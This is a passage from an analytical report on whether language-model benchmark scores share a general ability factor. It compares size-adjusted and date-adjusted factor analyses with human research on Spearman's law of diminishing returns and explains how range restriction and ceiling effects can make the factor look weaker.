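score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(log n − β)))

Here n is the number of parameters and c is the score from guessing. The curve is S-shaped, rising from c for the smallest models towards 1 for the largest. β sets the size at which the score is halfway between c and 1, and α sets how steeply the curve rises. Size explained 52% of the variance on a task about humorous changes to names, but only 12% on a logic puzzle about who is lying.

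Subtracting these predictions lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, and the first component's share from about 62% to 49%. For the correlation to fall that much, the formula for residuals implies that size would have to account for about 31% of the variance in a typical subtask, which is well within the range of Kearns's fits. So size produced about 0.31 of the original 0.64 correlation, or nearly half.

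The adjusted factor is about as strong as the general factor in people, where typical correlations between tests would give the first component 48 to 53% of the variance on 19 tests. But all the subtasks are multiple-choice questions in text, so the adjusted factor might well be weaker than the human one on a battery as broad as a full set of human tests.

Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. He proposes a structured capabilities model, which has two stages:

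1. Size informs capabilities. Each capability is a multiple of the logarithm of the parameter count, plus a remainder that size does not explain.
2. Capabilities inform scores. Each subtask score is a weighted sum of the capabilities, plus an error specific to that subtask.

Ordinary factor analysis has only the second stage, so a factor can absorb the effect of model size without the analyst noticing. Earlier scaling-law methods used size, but they estimated capabilities from principal components instead of factors. Kearns also transformed the scores to straighten the S-shaped curves, because his software could fit only straight-line relationships.

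The structured model has three main factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance, in place of the single factor with 72%. The largest covers counting and looking things up, and starts to improve in fairly small models. The second covers sarcasm and logical deduction, and improves at larger sizes. The third covers tasks with many steps to keep track of, and is mostly found in the largest models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers hundreds of models on twelve benchmarks, likewise reports that different skills benefit from different ways of using computing power. Size seems to improve every skill, but at different rates.

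However, the 72% factor must have split because Kearns transformed the scores, not because he added size to the statistical model. When he fitted the transformed scores without size, the three main factors had almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). He also allowed the factors to correlate, so a general dimension could still lie behind them, as it does behind the three factors of Burnell and colleagues. Adding size improved two statistics that weigh a model's fit against its complexity. This shows that size helps explain the scores, but not that the general factor consists only of size.

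Kearns's prediction test suggests that the factor does not just reflect model size. He withheld each subtask in turn, fitted each method to the lowest 80% of scores on it, and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 with size alone, 1.47 with principal components and 1.16 with the structured model. The last two do not differ significantly (p = 0.64), but both did far better than size alone, so a model's results on other subtasks add a lot of information beyond its parameter count. Some of this information may come from narrower abilities and some from differences in training between models of the same size.

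### Adjusting for release date

Companies rarely publish the parameter counts of their strongest models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The 96 configurations with complete scores came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026.

Zhu calls four of the twelve benchmarks economic, meaning they imitate paid work or tasks with several steps. In GDPval, judges compare pairs of answers to professional tasks. In Terminal-Bench v2.1, models complete tasks by typing computer commands. τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test whether a model can serve a simulated customer while following company policy. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions.

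Zhu fixed four hypotheses in advance, one of them in two parts. According to file timestamps, the plan was complete 59 minutes before the leaderboard snapshot.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| The factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it | 50.5% | Yes |
| Date adjustment weakens the factor | Share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
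| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor after date adjustment | Only one factor kept | No |
| Several factors predict economic benchmarks better than one index | Interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Gain of 0.037, interval 0.019 to 0.055 | Yes, with linear methods |

In the unadjusted scores, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu then regressed each benchmark's scores on model release date and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

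That fall is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so the data are compatible with no fall. Missing the threshold by a tenth of a point means little, especially because Zhu based the threshold on a misreading of Kearns's 72% and 41% as the factor's share before and after a correction for size. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, which left 89, the share fell by 24.1 points, from 90.2% to 66.1%.

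Removing a few near-copies raised the share from 74.5% to 90.2%, which suggests that the share is unstable. This is probably because of how Zhu's method, maximum-likelihood factor analysis, chooses its first factor. That method gives extra weight to benchmarks with little specific variance, so the first factor need not be the dimension with the most shared variance.

Zhu's other figures suggest a stronger dimension. The three factors together account for 10.45 of the battery's 12 units of variance. The first principal component accounts for 9.53 units, and nearly all of this must be shared variance, because variation specific to each benchmark mostly cancels out when twelve scores are added together. A single dimension therefore accounts for about 90% of the common variance. Zhu also found shares above 90% in checks with ranks and with transformed scores.

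The average correlation is a more stable measure. A straight-line trend in release date explains 47.7% of the variance in Zhu's first factor. If the general dimension follows date equally closely, date accounts for about 38% of the variance in a typical benchmark. Adjusting for date would then lower the average correlation from 0.79 to about 0.66, and the first-component share from 79% to about 69%. This is a rough estimate, but it is consistent with parallel analysis, which still showed one factor in the adjusted scores. It also implies that the trend produced nearly half of the original correlation, similar to Kearns's result for size.

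Zhu also tried to adjust for date and training compute together, using the 58 models with known compute. Date alone lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, but date and compute together lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu suggests the drop was smaller because the two variables split their shared variance, but a joint regression removes everything either variable can explain, regardless of the split. Chance is a more likely explanation, given how few models there are and how unstable the share is.

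### Do the economic benchmarks measure something separate?

Parallel analysis kept only one factor after date adjustment, so by Zhu's rule the economic benchmarks have no factor of their own. Zhu still extracted three factors to see what they would look like. All four economic benchmarks loaded most strongly on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, loaded on it at 0.82, and a test of broad knowledge that penalises made-up answers loaded at 0.69. The factor looks more like a mixture of tool use and reliability than like economic value. It also correlated at 0.67 with one of the other two factors.

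Zhu then tested whether several factors help to predict a benchmark left out of the analysis. Zhu set aside one benchmark and divided the 96 configurations into five groups. Zhu used four of the groups to extract factors from the other eleven benchmarks and estimate how those factors relate to the omitted one, then predicted the fifth group's scores on it. Zhu repeated this for each group. The table shows how much of the variance in the economic benchmarks each kind of information predicted, using the statistical method that worked best for it.

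| Information used | Variance predicted |
|---|---|
| Release date and size | 46% |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| First of three factors | 11% |
| All three factors | 81% |
| All three factors plus details such as date and size | 80% |

The plain average gives much better predictions than release date and size, so the general dimension reflects more than newer and larger models being better. Adding date and size to the three factors doesn't improve the predictions.

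Three factors do slightly better than the average, reducing squared error by 0.037 on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. The improvement is clear for three of the four economic benchmarks, but the interval for the fourth, τ²-Bench, includes zero.

This result is compatible with finding only one factor. Parallel analysis can easily miss a second factor when the first is this large, but a prediction test can detect much weaker structure. For example, Terminal-Bench v2.1 and Terminal-Bench Hard are similar, so a model's result on one should help predict its result on the other even if we already know its general level. A few pairs of similar tests like this could improve predictions without producing a second factor large enough for parallel analysis to keep.

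Three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, and the average gain across all eight was 0.048, so the gain is not specific to economic tasks. Zhu hid the economic benchmarks one at a time, leaving the other three among the predictors. Hiding all four at once would better show whether they share something that the academic benchmarks lack.

Part of the gain may come from better weighting of the benchmarks rather than from separate abilities. The plain average weights all eleven benchmarks equally. Even if a single ability explained everything the benchmarks share, an index that gave more weight to the better measures of it would predict more accurately, and using three factors allows this reweighting. The gain grew from 0.021 with two factors to 0.059 with five, but more factors also allow more flexible weights. The plain average clearly loses some information,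 but the test doesn't show whether that information concerns narrower abilities.

The three factors' advantage over the plain average also depends on the statistical method. Zhu's main results use ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs and keeps the weights small. Another linear method gave nearly the same gain, 0.036. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors did worse than the plain average on all four economic benchmarks, by 0.23 with random forests and 0.18 with gradient boosting.

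A decision tree sorts models into groups by checking one input at a time, such as whether a factor score is above some value, and predicts each group's average score. It needs many such splits to approximate a sum of three inputs, and Zhu's training sets had only about 77 configurations. Zhu's method of calculating the factor scores probably made this harder, because it removes from each factor most of what that factor shares with the other two. A model's general level is therefore spread across all three scores and reappears only when they are added together. This would also explain why the first factor alone predicted just 11% of the variance. Ridge regression can easily add the scores. Trees can't do this easily, but the plain average gives them the general level as a single number.

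The tree methods also predicted less accurately than ridge regression when they used only the plain average, so their failure with three factors is weak evidence that one index is enough. It does show that the advantage of using several factors is small enough to disappear when the method is poorly chosen.

### Comparing models released at the same time

The correlation between two benchmarks can be converted into the chance that, of two randomly chosen models, the one that does better on the first benchmark also does better on the second. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, Kearns's average correlation of 0.64 means that this happens about 73% of the time, or about 67% after adjustment for size, where 50% would be chance. For Zhu's frontier models, adjustment lowers the figure from about 80% to about 73%, using the estimated correlation of 0.66. Among models of the same date, an overall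 score still helps predict which one will do better on a particular task, but the prediction will be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Another check that doesn't require fitting a trend is to divide models by release period. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) split the 53 models they tested into those from before October 2024 and those from that month onwards. They labelled each capability benchmark by what its designers meant it to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. In both periods, benchmarks with the same label correlated no more strongly than benchmarks with different labels. The difference was −0.01 among the older models and 0.00 among the newer ones. If the long time span had been hiding separate reasoning and knowledge abilities, they should have started to appear within each period.

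Distinct groups of related benchmarks might still appear in a comparison of models closer in age and size. Each of the two periods covers many months of progress, and the open models that Desai and colleagues tested range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Most of their capability benchmarks are also fairly old. Epoch AI compared rankings on a different set of benchmarks and found somewhat higher correlations within categories than between them.

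Neither Kearns nor Zhu compared models that were alike in both size and release date. Kearns's models of equal size could be a year or more apart, and the newer ones usually had better training. Zhu's models of equal date could be a company's largest model and a small, cheap version of it, or the same model with more or less time to reason. The small version will usually do worse on nearly every benchmark, which produces a general factor even among models released at the same time. Kearns adjusted only for size and Zhu only for date, so some of the correlation that remained in each study must come from the other variable.

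Both adjusted figures are therefore probably too high for someone choosing between the leading models of several companies in the same month. Those models are similar in age and resources, and their smaller differences in overall ability lower the correlations further. An overall index may still rule out weak candidates, but scores on benchmarks close to the intended work matter more for choosing among the rest.

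## Do abilities become more separate in people of high ability?

Abilities probably do become more separate in people of high ability, but the effect is small in many samples, and statistical artefacts could produce some or all of it. In this effect, called differentiation, the general factor weakens as ability rises, so specific abilities account for more of the differences between people. This weakening is in addition to the fall in correlations that occurs automatically when test takers have similar ability. Psychologists have looked for differentiation for almost a century.

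### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

In 1927 Spearman compared two groups of children on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.47 among 78 normal children and 0.78 among 22 children he labelled "defective", according to *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities Across the Life Span* (Tucker-Drob, 2009). At those correlations, the first component would explain about 51% of the variance in the first group and 80% in the second.

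Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and he explained the result by analogy with a steam engine, which doesn't go twice as fast on twice as much coal. If extra g adds less and less to a test score, differences in g among able people produce only small differences in their scores, and specific abilities account for a larger share of the differences. Arden and Plomin (2007) point out in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* that he offered only this analogy as an explanation, and did so tentatively. Later psychologists named the idea Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

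More recent explanations involve a bottleneck. In Anderson's 1992 theory, people have separate mental routines for different kinds of problem, but all the routines run on one basic processing mechanism. A slow mechanism holds back every routine, while a fast one lets each routine work as well as its own quality allows. A simple version of the theory sets each test score to the lower of the person's central capacity and the relevant skill.

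| Person | Central capacity | Verbal skill | Spatial skill | Verbal score | Spatial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 90 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 90 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| D | 95 | 90 | 60 | 90 | 60 |

A has the same skills as C, and B has the same skills as D. Of A and B, the person with more central capacity does better on both tests, while C and D each do better than the other on one test.

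Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, object that the argument works only for tests of moderate difficulty. They use the analogy of weightlifting, where a little extra strength helps a weak person lift a moderate weight but makes no difference to a strong one. If the weight is very heavy, the extra strength doesn't help the weak person but may let the strong one lift it. Correlations could therefore be higher among able people on hard enough tests.

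The first study tested the argument about difficulty on 25 high-scoring and 20 low-scoring boys at an Australian school. Some tasks required the boys to do two things at once, such as finding hidden shapes while listening for a changed note. The tests shared more variance in the high-scoring group, the reverse of what Spearman's law predicts. In a second study with easy tests of perceptual speed, the correlations were the same in both groups. With so few boys, each correlation is uncertain by 0.3 or more, so the argument is more persuasive than the data.

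### Dividing people by ability

Few researchers took up Spearman's idea until Detterman and Daniel revived it in 1989. They took the people whose scores were used to set the norms for two Wechsler intelligence tests, one for adults and one for children, and divided them into five ability groups. According to Tucker-Drob, they found that the average correlation between subtests fell from about 0.7 in the lowest groups (IQ below 78) to about 0.4 in the highest (IQ above 122). At a correlation of 0.7, whichever of two people does better on one subtest also does better on another about 75% of the time, compared with about 63% at 0.4.

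Selecting people of similar ability lowers the correlations. If IQ follows a bell curve, the selection should affect these two bands about equally, because they are equally far from the average of 100. In practice, though, the abler group may have less spread in its scores, which alone would lower its correlations. The psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that abler groups usually had less spread, as Hernández-Orallo (2019) notes in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*.

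Several later studies therefore built low- and high-ability groups with similar score distributions. The table shows the percentage of variance the general factor explained in the low-ability group minus the percentage it explained in the high-ability group. The twin figures come from Arden and Plomin, and the rest from Tucker-Drob's review. The methods differ somewhat between rows.

| Sample | People | Extra variance in the low-ability group |
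|---|---|---|
| Schoolchildren aged 14 to 17 | 10,500 | about 2 points |
| University applicants | 3,430 | about 2 points |
| British twins aged 7, 9 and 10 | 1,645 to 9,632, depending on age | 2 to 4 points |
| Children aged 6 to 18 | 2,375 | about 10 points |
| Adults aged 20 to 54 | 823 | about 12 points |
| People aged 2 to 95 | 6,359 | 23 points |

The general factor is stronger in the low-ability group in every row, but the difference ranges from trivial to very large. It tends to be larger in samples that cover more ages or a wider range of ability. Narrower samples, such as university applicants, include few people of very low ability. This pattern fits Fogarty and Stankov's suspicion that the law depends on very high correlations at the bottom of the range, where a serious impairment can affect everything a person does.

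The size of the difference also depends on how researchers form the groups. For the Irish schoolchildren in the first row, *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) quotes differences of 5 to 7 points. Splitting the children by verbal reasoning, for instance, gave a first-component share of 43.6% in the low group and 36.2% in the high group.

The twins in Arden and Plomin's study took four tests at each age. The researchers divided the children at the mean of the test with the highest loading, then compared how much of the variance in the other three tests the first component explained in each half. They did this for two samples at each age, with one twin from each pair in each sample. The first component explained more of the variance in the lower half in all six comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant only at age 7, when the share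 averaged 45.8% in the lower half and 41.7% in the upper half. The six results aren't independent, because the two samples consist of siblings and the same families took part at different ages.

The four-point difference is larger than it sounds, because even three unrelated tests would give a share of 33%. Under the formula for equal correlations, the shares at age 7 correspond to average correlations of about 0.19 and 0.12, a fall of about a third from a very low starting point.

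*Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* (Hajovsky, Niileksela and colleagues, 2023) grouped American schoolchildren by an ability score from tests left out of the rest of the analysis, then measured how well other cognitive scores predicted reading. General ability (g) had a larger effect on reading in the bottom quarter of children than in the others. After removing the part due to g, broad abilities such as working memory had similar effects at every level. Broad abilities were therefore more important among abler children only relative to g, which had a smaller effect in those children.

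### Letting the loadings change

Dividing people into groups throws away information, and the cut-offs are arbitrary. A nonlinear or moderated factor model analyses everyone together and lets a test's dependence on g change gradually as g rises. In Tucker-Drob's version, each ability score depends on g and on its square. Leaving out the terms for age, the equation is

score = a + b·g + c·g² + u

where u is the part that g doesn't explain. The slope of this curve, b + 2c·g, acts as the loading at each level of g. If c is zero, the loading is the same for everyone, as in ordinary factor analysis. If c is negative, the loading falls as g rises.

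If b is 0.7 and c is −0.05, with g measured in standard deviations from the average, the loading is 0.9 for people two standard deviations below average and 0.5 for people two above. If u also has a variance of 0.5 at every level of g, two such tests would correlate at about 0.62 in a group centred on the lower level and about 0.33 in an equally spread group centred on the higher one. A small curvature can therefore produce a difference as large as the one Detterman and Daniel found.

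Tucker-Drob fitted this model to seven broad abilities in 6,273 Americans aged 4 to 101. He controlled for age because abilities rise together as children grow up. The results consistently supported ability differentiation. They were very similar when he kept only people within one standard deviation of the average, so the effect doesn't depend on people with severe impairments.

Two other studies using nonlinear models also found that abilities are more separate in people of high ability. *General Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities in Adolescence* reports this pattern among 7,127 American students who took a computerised test that adapts to each person. Stronger students get harder questions, so their scores are less likely to bunch together at the top. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (Breit, Brunner and colleagues, 2025)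 reports it at all ages in 4,129 people from the German Wechsler samples. According to Petrova's *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower* (2026), the effect was fairly stable in childhood, rose sharply from the middle teens to the late twenties, and then moderated.

### A century of mixed results

*Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017) is the largest attempt to combine the evidence, covering 408 studies from 106 articles. Blum and Holling found that both the average correlation between tests and the tests' loadings on g fall as ability rises, and that this pattern had hardly changed over a hundred years of data.

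The studies behind the average disagree considerably. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* (Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues, 2021) reports that only a little more than half of them directly confirmed the law. A small real effect could produce this pattern, since many studies would be too small to detect it, but some of the contrary results come from large samples. A study of Danish military draftees found no convincing support for the law in two samples of more than 25,000 each. Wechsler standardisation samples from the United States, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands also showed no differentiation, although the German ones did.

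Korneev and colleagues also report that Hartung and colleagues criticised the meta-analysis for leaving out recent studies with better methods. Hartung, Doebler and colleagues' own study, *Dedifferentiation and differentiation of intelligence in adults across age* (2018), tracked changes in a factor model along a continuous scale, without dividing people into groups. It found that the correlation between fluid and crystallised intelligence did not change with years of education. But education is a rough stand-in for ability, so this is weak evidence against the law.

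A later review, *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), partly answers their objection. It includes only studies that its authors judged methodologically sound, 51 in all, with 264,300 participants. Most of them supported ability differentiation in both children and adults, with effects large enough to matter in practice.

Age tends to have the opposite effect. Blum and Holling found that correlations and loadings rise with age. The American students' abilities became more closely related between 12 and 17. Among the British twins, the first component's share of the variance rose from 48% at age 7 to 54% at age 10, although the twins took different tests at each age. In Breit and colleagues' samples, however, the general factor weakened in early childhood, strengthened from about age eight into early adulthood, and weakened again from the thirties to about sixty.

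Children become much more able as they grow up, but in most of these studies the general factor does not weaken steadily through adolescence. This suggests that higher ability alone is not enough to weaken it. Being more able than other people of the same age seems to have a different effect from becoming more able over time.

### How the effect could arise by accident

Differentiation is hard to measure because the result depends on the scale of the scores. Using a model with changing loadings requires that ten extra points represent the same gain in ability at the bottom of a test as at the top, which isn't guaranteed on most tests. In simulations, Tucker-Drob showed that adding easy or difficult questions can make the relationship between scores and ability nonlinear enough to create a false appearance of differentiation or its opposite. He therefore used scores from a statistical model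 that accounts for each question's difficulty, and checked that they did not cluster at either end of the scale.

Korneev and colleagues tested whether moderated factor models can identify a real effect, using three artificial data sets with similar correlations. The first contained real differentiation, the second imitated tests with more easy questions than hard ones, and the third simulated a normal population with everyone above a certain level of ability removed. They then let the tests' loadings on two group factors change with overall ability.

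Korneev and colleagues found that the loadings fell in all three data sets, most steeply in the one from which they had removed people. When they also let the specific variance change, the data set with too many easy questions no longer resembled real differentiation, but the one with people removed still did, though more weakly. They concluded that the method could not clearly separate real differentiation from the effects of easy questions or missing people.

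Another possible cause is disturbance, meaning anything that lowers a person's performance on the day, such as illness, low motivation or trouble understanding the instructions. Sorjonen and Melin simulated 10,000 people whose scores depended on g equally strongly at every level. They multiplied all of each person's scores by a single number between 0 and 1, so at 0.6, true scores of 100 and 110 became 60 and 66. When they grouped these people by score, Spearman's law appeared, but it did not appear without disturbance. People with severe disturbance end up in the low-scoring groups, where differences in disturbance move all the scores together and so raise the correlations.

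More recent research uses three stricter criteria:

- The distribution of g has a longer tail at the low end.
- The variance that g doesn't explain increases with g.
- The loadings fall as g rises.

Disturbance can also satisfy these criteria. When most simulated people had little disturbance and a few had a lot, which is quite plausible in a real testing session, all three criteria were met in 81% of the simulations, compared with none when there was no disturbance. However, a lasting deficit in some central mental process would affect scores in the same way, and this is Detterman's explanation of the law. One round of testing can't distinguish such a deficit from a temporary disturbance, but testing the same people again on another day would help.

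The first two criteria also tend to conflict. In *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance*, Sorjonen, Madison and Melin (2021) calculated each person's average score and how much that person's scores varied around it. In intelligence tests, reaction times and Olympic decathlons, people with higher averages had more even scores. In a fourth data set, of Americans' incomes over 15 years, higher earners' incomes varied more.

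The law requires the distribution of general ability to have a long lower tail and unexplained variance to rise with ability. When better performers are more even, the distribution tends to have the long lower tail, but unexplained variance falls with ability. When better performers are more variable, the reverse happens. Across 2,469 subsamples of the four data sets, the chance of satisfying both criteria was 1.3%. These patterns can't be specific to intelligence, since they also appear in athletics and earnings. A study that fails to meet both criteria isn't strong evidence against the law, because real differentiation could easily fail to meet them too.

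The evidence supports the direction of the effect fairly well, but not its size or cause. In samples without many people of very low ability, the general factor probably accounts for 2 to 10 percentage points less variance in the abler group. Ceiling effects and severe impairments don't easily explain Tucker-Drob's result for people near the average, though disturbance remains a possible explanation. The general factor doesn't disappear, since subtests still correlated at about 0.4 in Detterman and Daniel's ablest groups.

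### What the law would predict for language models

Suppose a stronger and a weaker group of models have the same spread of overall ability, and the benchmarks are difficult enough for both. If Spearman's law applied to language models, benchmarks would correlate less in the stronger group and have lower loadings on the general factor. A strong model's result on one benchmark would then be a poorer guide to its results on the others. The stronger models could still be better at everything.

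With Zhu's 96 configurations, we could detect an effect only if it were much stronger than in most human samples. If we split them into two equal groups, a correlation of 0.8 in either group would have a margin of error of about 0.1, and the true margin would be larger because some configurations are near-copies of others. The four-point difference among the seven-year-old twins was statistically significant with about 2,400 children in each group.

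The bottleneck explanation may also apply to language models. A model that can't follow instructions or keep to the required answer format will fail most benchmarks, whatever else it has learned. Once it can, differences in its other abilities start to show. This would weaken the general factor as models go from very poor to reasonably good, but not necessarily at the frontier, where every model can already follow simple instructions. The strongest models might have a different bottleneck, such as keeping track of a long task, which would keep their general factor strong. Fogarty and Stankov's argument instead implies that the general factor would be weak among weak models on very hard benchmarks, because those models mostly guess, and guesses don't correlate.

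Applying the analogy to models also requires deciding what counts as ability. Sorting models by score is closest to the human studies, as long as the later analysis leaves out the benchmark used for sorting. Sorting by release date is more like comparing human age groups, where correlations between abilities often rise with age. That comparison is loose, because a new model is usually a different system rather than the same one at a later age. Sorting by size has no obvious human equivalent, and it puts large old models in the "able" group with newer ones that outperform them. The three methods could give different answers for the same set of models.

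Companies and testers also often select models by capability. In Korneev and colleagues' simulation, selecting people by ability was enough to create the appearance of differentiation. Developers can choose to concentrate on coding or on conversation. If the leading companies chose differently from one another, correlations between abilities would fall among their models even if no bottleneck had disappeared.

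Hernández-Orallo tested the law on AI systems before modern language models existed. He used the results of 23 game-playing programs on 245 tasks (49 video games with five levels each). The average correlation between tasks was only 0.11, so the general factor was already very weak. He ranked the programs by performance and compared overlapping groups from the weakest to the strongest, but found no consistent fall in the correlations. When he gave harder tasks to the stronger groups, the correlations rose slightly in some comparisons, as expected from Fogarty and Stankov's argument. A second experiment, with simple artificial agents in miniature worlds, also showed no diminishing returns. He also considered the opposite hypothesis, a law of "augmenting returns" in which more capable systems are also more general, but his results did not clearly support that either.

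## What can make the factor look weaker when it is not?

An analyst who looks only at the strongest models will usually find a weaker general factor, even if abilities are related exactly as they are in other models. Strong models differ less in overall ability, and many of their scores are close to the maximum. The sample is also small, many of the models share an ancestor, and different organisations test them in different ways. These last three problems can make the factor look either weaker or stronger than it is.

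### Range restriction

Suppose a model's score on each of five benchmarks is its general ability plus a part specific to that benchmark. Across all models, general ability has a variance of 4 and each specific part has a variance of 1, so each score has a variance of 5. Any two benchmarks share the 4 that comes from general ability, so they correlate at 4/5 = 0.80. The first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 + 4 × 0.80 = 4.2, so the first component explains 4.2/5 = 84% of the variance.

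If we now keep only the frontier models, the variance of general ability might be only 0.5, because these models are all strong. They are still as uneven as other models, so each specific part keeps its variance of 1. The correlation falls to 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 and the share to 47%, an effect called range restriction. Every benchmark still depends on general ability as much as before, because a model that is one unit more able still scores one unit higher on all five.

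A real separation of abilities can produce the same figures. Across the full range of models, the general variance is 4. If developers specialised so much that each specific part had a variance of 8, the correlation would be 4/12 = 0.33 and the share would again be 47%. The figures match because correlations depend only on the ratio of general to specific variance, and 0.5 to 1 is the same ratio as 4 to 8. Abilities can also separate if each unit of general ability adds only 0.35 to a score instead of 1.

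| Case | Score gain per unit of general ability | General variance | Specific variance | Score variance | Correlation | First-component share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.80 | 84% |
| Frontier models only | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 47% |
| Models specialise | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 0.33 | 47% |
| Benchmarks depend less on general ability | 0.35 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 47% |

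Standardising the scores sets the variance of every benchmark to 1, which hides the differences between the last three rows. The standardised loading is 0.58 in all three. Telling them apart requires the unstandardised loading (the score gain per unit of general ability) and the residual variance (the score variance that the factor doesn't explain). Specialisation is easy to recognise because the residual variance is 8 instead of 1.

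Range restriction is harder to distinguish from a fall in the loadings. Both produce scores with a variance of 1.5, of which any two benchmarks share 0.5, so the frontier scores alone can't show which occurred. The analyst has to place weak and strong models on one scale of general ability, for example with a separate set of benchmarks, and then check how much each extra unit of ability adds to the scores.

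If one frontier model scores higher than another on one benchmark, it also scores higher on a second benchmark about 61% of the time, compared with 80% across all models. This lower rate does not mean that newer models' abilities depend less on a general factor.

Range restriction can lower correlations a lot even when the selection is mild. In one of the populations that Korneev and colleagues simulated, removing the top 28% of people lowered the average correlation between tests of different abilities from about 0.57 to 0.33.

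The way the analyst picks the frontier models can also make the factor look weaker. Meredith showed in *Notes on Factorial Invariance* (1964) that when a factor model holds in a population, the same unstandardised loadings hold in groups selected from it, as long as nobody selects directly on the test scores. Choosing models by release date could meet this condition, but choosing the highest scorers on the battery does not.

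For example, if abilities follow a bell curve, general ability has a variance of 0.83 among the top tenth of models by average score on the five benchmarks. That variance alone would give a correlation of 0.45 between benchmarks, but the actual correlation is 0.34. A model with only fairly high general ability can get into the top tenth if its specific abilities are high, so general and specific strengths partly offset each other within the group. Among models with the same average, the correlation is −0.25, because a model that scores higher on one benchmark must score lower on the others. The same arithmetic explains the average correlation of −0.24 that Krakauer found among five benchmarks after removing the first component.

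### Ceiling effects

A score can't exceed 100%, so the same gain in ability adds fewer points as models approach the maximum. Analysts often describe this with a logistic curve:

score = 100 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. At that point, the score rises at a rate of 25 points per unit of ability. The rate falls to 9 points at a score of 90% and 4.75 at 95%. It falls symmetrically toward 0%, so scores near 0% on a very hard benchmark also change little as ability increases.

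Suppose six models differ in a single ability, and nothing else affects their scores.

| Ability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmark (difficulty 0) | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Hard benchmark (difficulty 5) | 1% | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% |

Scores on the two benchmarks correlate at only 0.68, even though one ability completely determines both. This is because the easy benchmark mainly distinguishes weaker models from each other, while the hard one mainly distinguishes stronger models from each other.

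Measurement errors also distort ability estimates more when scores are near the ceiling. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports that rerunning a test can change a model's score by 1 to 3 points, and that using different testing software can change it by more than 5. A 3-point error shifts estimated ability by 0.12 units at a score of 50%, but by 0.63 units at 95%. If 3-point errors were typical on all five benchmarks in the earlier example, the frontier correlation of 0.33 would hardly change at scores near 50%, but would fall to about 0.26 at scores near 95%.

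Ceiling effects also occur when psychologists test able children. In *An Exploratory Comparative Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children*, mathematically gifted children averaged 16.6 on an arithmetic test with a maximum of 19, which probably lowered its correlations with other tests. *Cognitive Ability and Non-Ability Trait Predictors of Academic Achievement* reports that correlations may be somewhat underestimated even where fewer than about 5% of students had perfect scores.

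The usual fix is to replace each score with its logit, ln(score / (100 − score)), which reverses the logistic curve. For the six models above, this recovers the differences in ability exactly and raises the correlation to 1. In Zhu's results, most scores on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, were close to zero, and taking logits raised the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 91.8%. That share was unstable for other reasons too.

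Converting scores to logits can't recover differences in ability that a benchmark didn't measure. Two models that both answer every question correctly may still differ greatly in ability. The logit of a perfect score is also infinite, so *The Price of Intelligence* treats 100% as 99.9%, which has a logit of 6.9. Treating it as 99.99% would give 9.2, so this arbitrary choice changes apparent ability by more than two units.

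Logits also magnify small errors at the extremes. A rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than 17 times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%, although each may come from a single question. If 3% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, very capable models will level off at about 97%, and chance differences around that level will look like differences in ability on the logit scale.

Nobody knows the true shape of the curve that relates capability to benchmark scores. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, points out that the logistic is a convention and that other curves can fit the scores just as well. Using the wrong curve could make the general factor appear to weaken as capability rises when it does not.

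Forcing the scores into a bell curve instead can also make the factor look weaker when it is not. When Korneev and colleagues did this to the population from which they had removed the top 28%, the loadings fell with ability and the residual variances rose, almost exactly as in their data with real differentiation. Before the rescaling, the residual variances had stayed roughly constant, a useful sign that the factor had not really weakened.

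### When the benchmarks change

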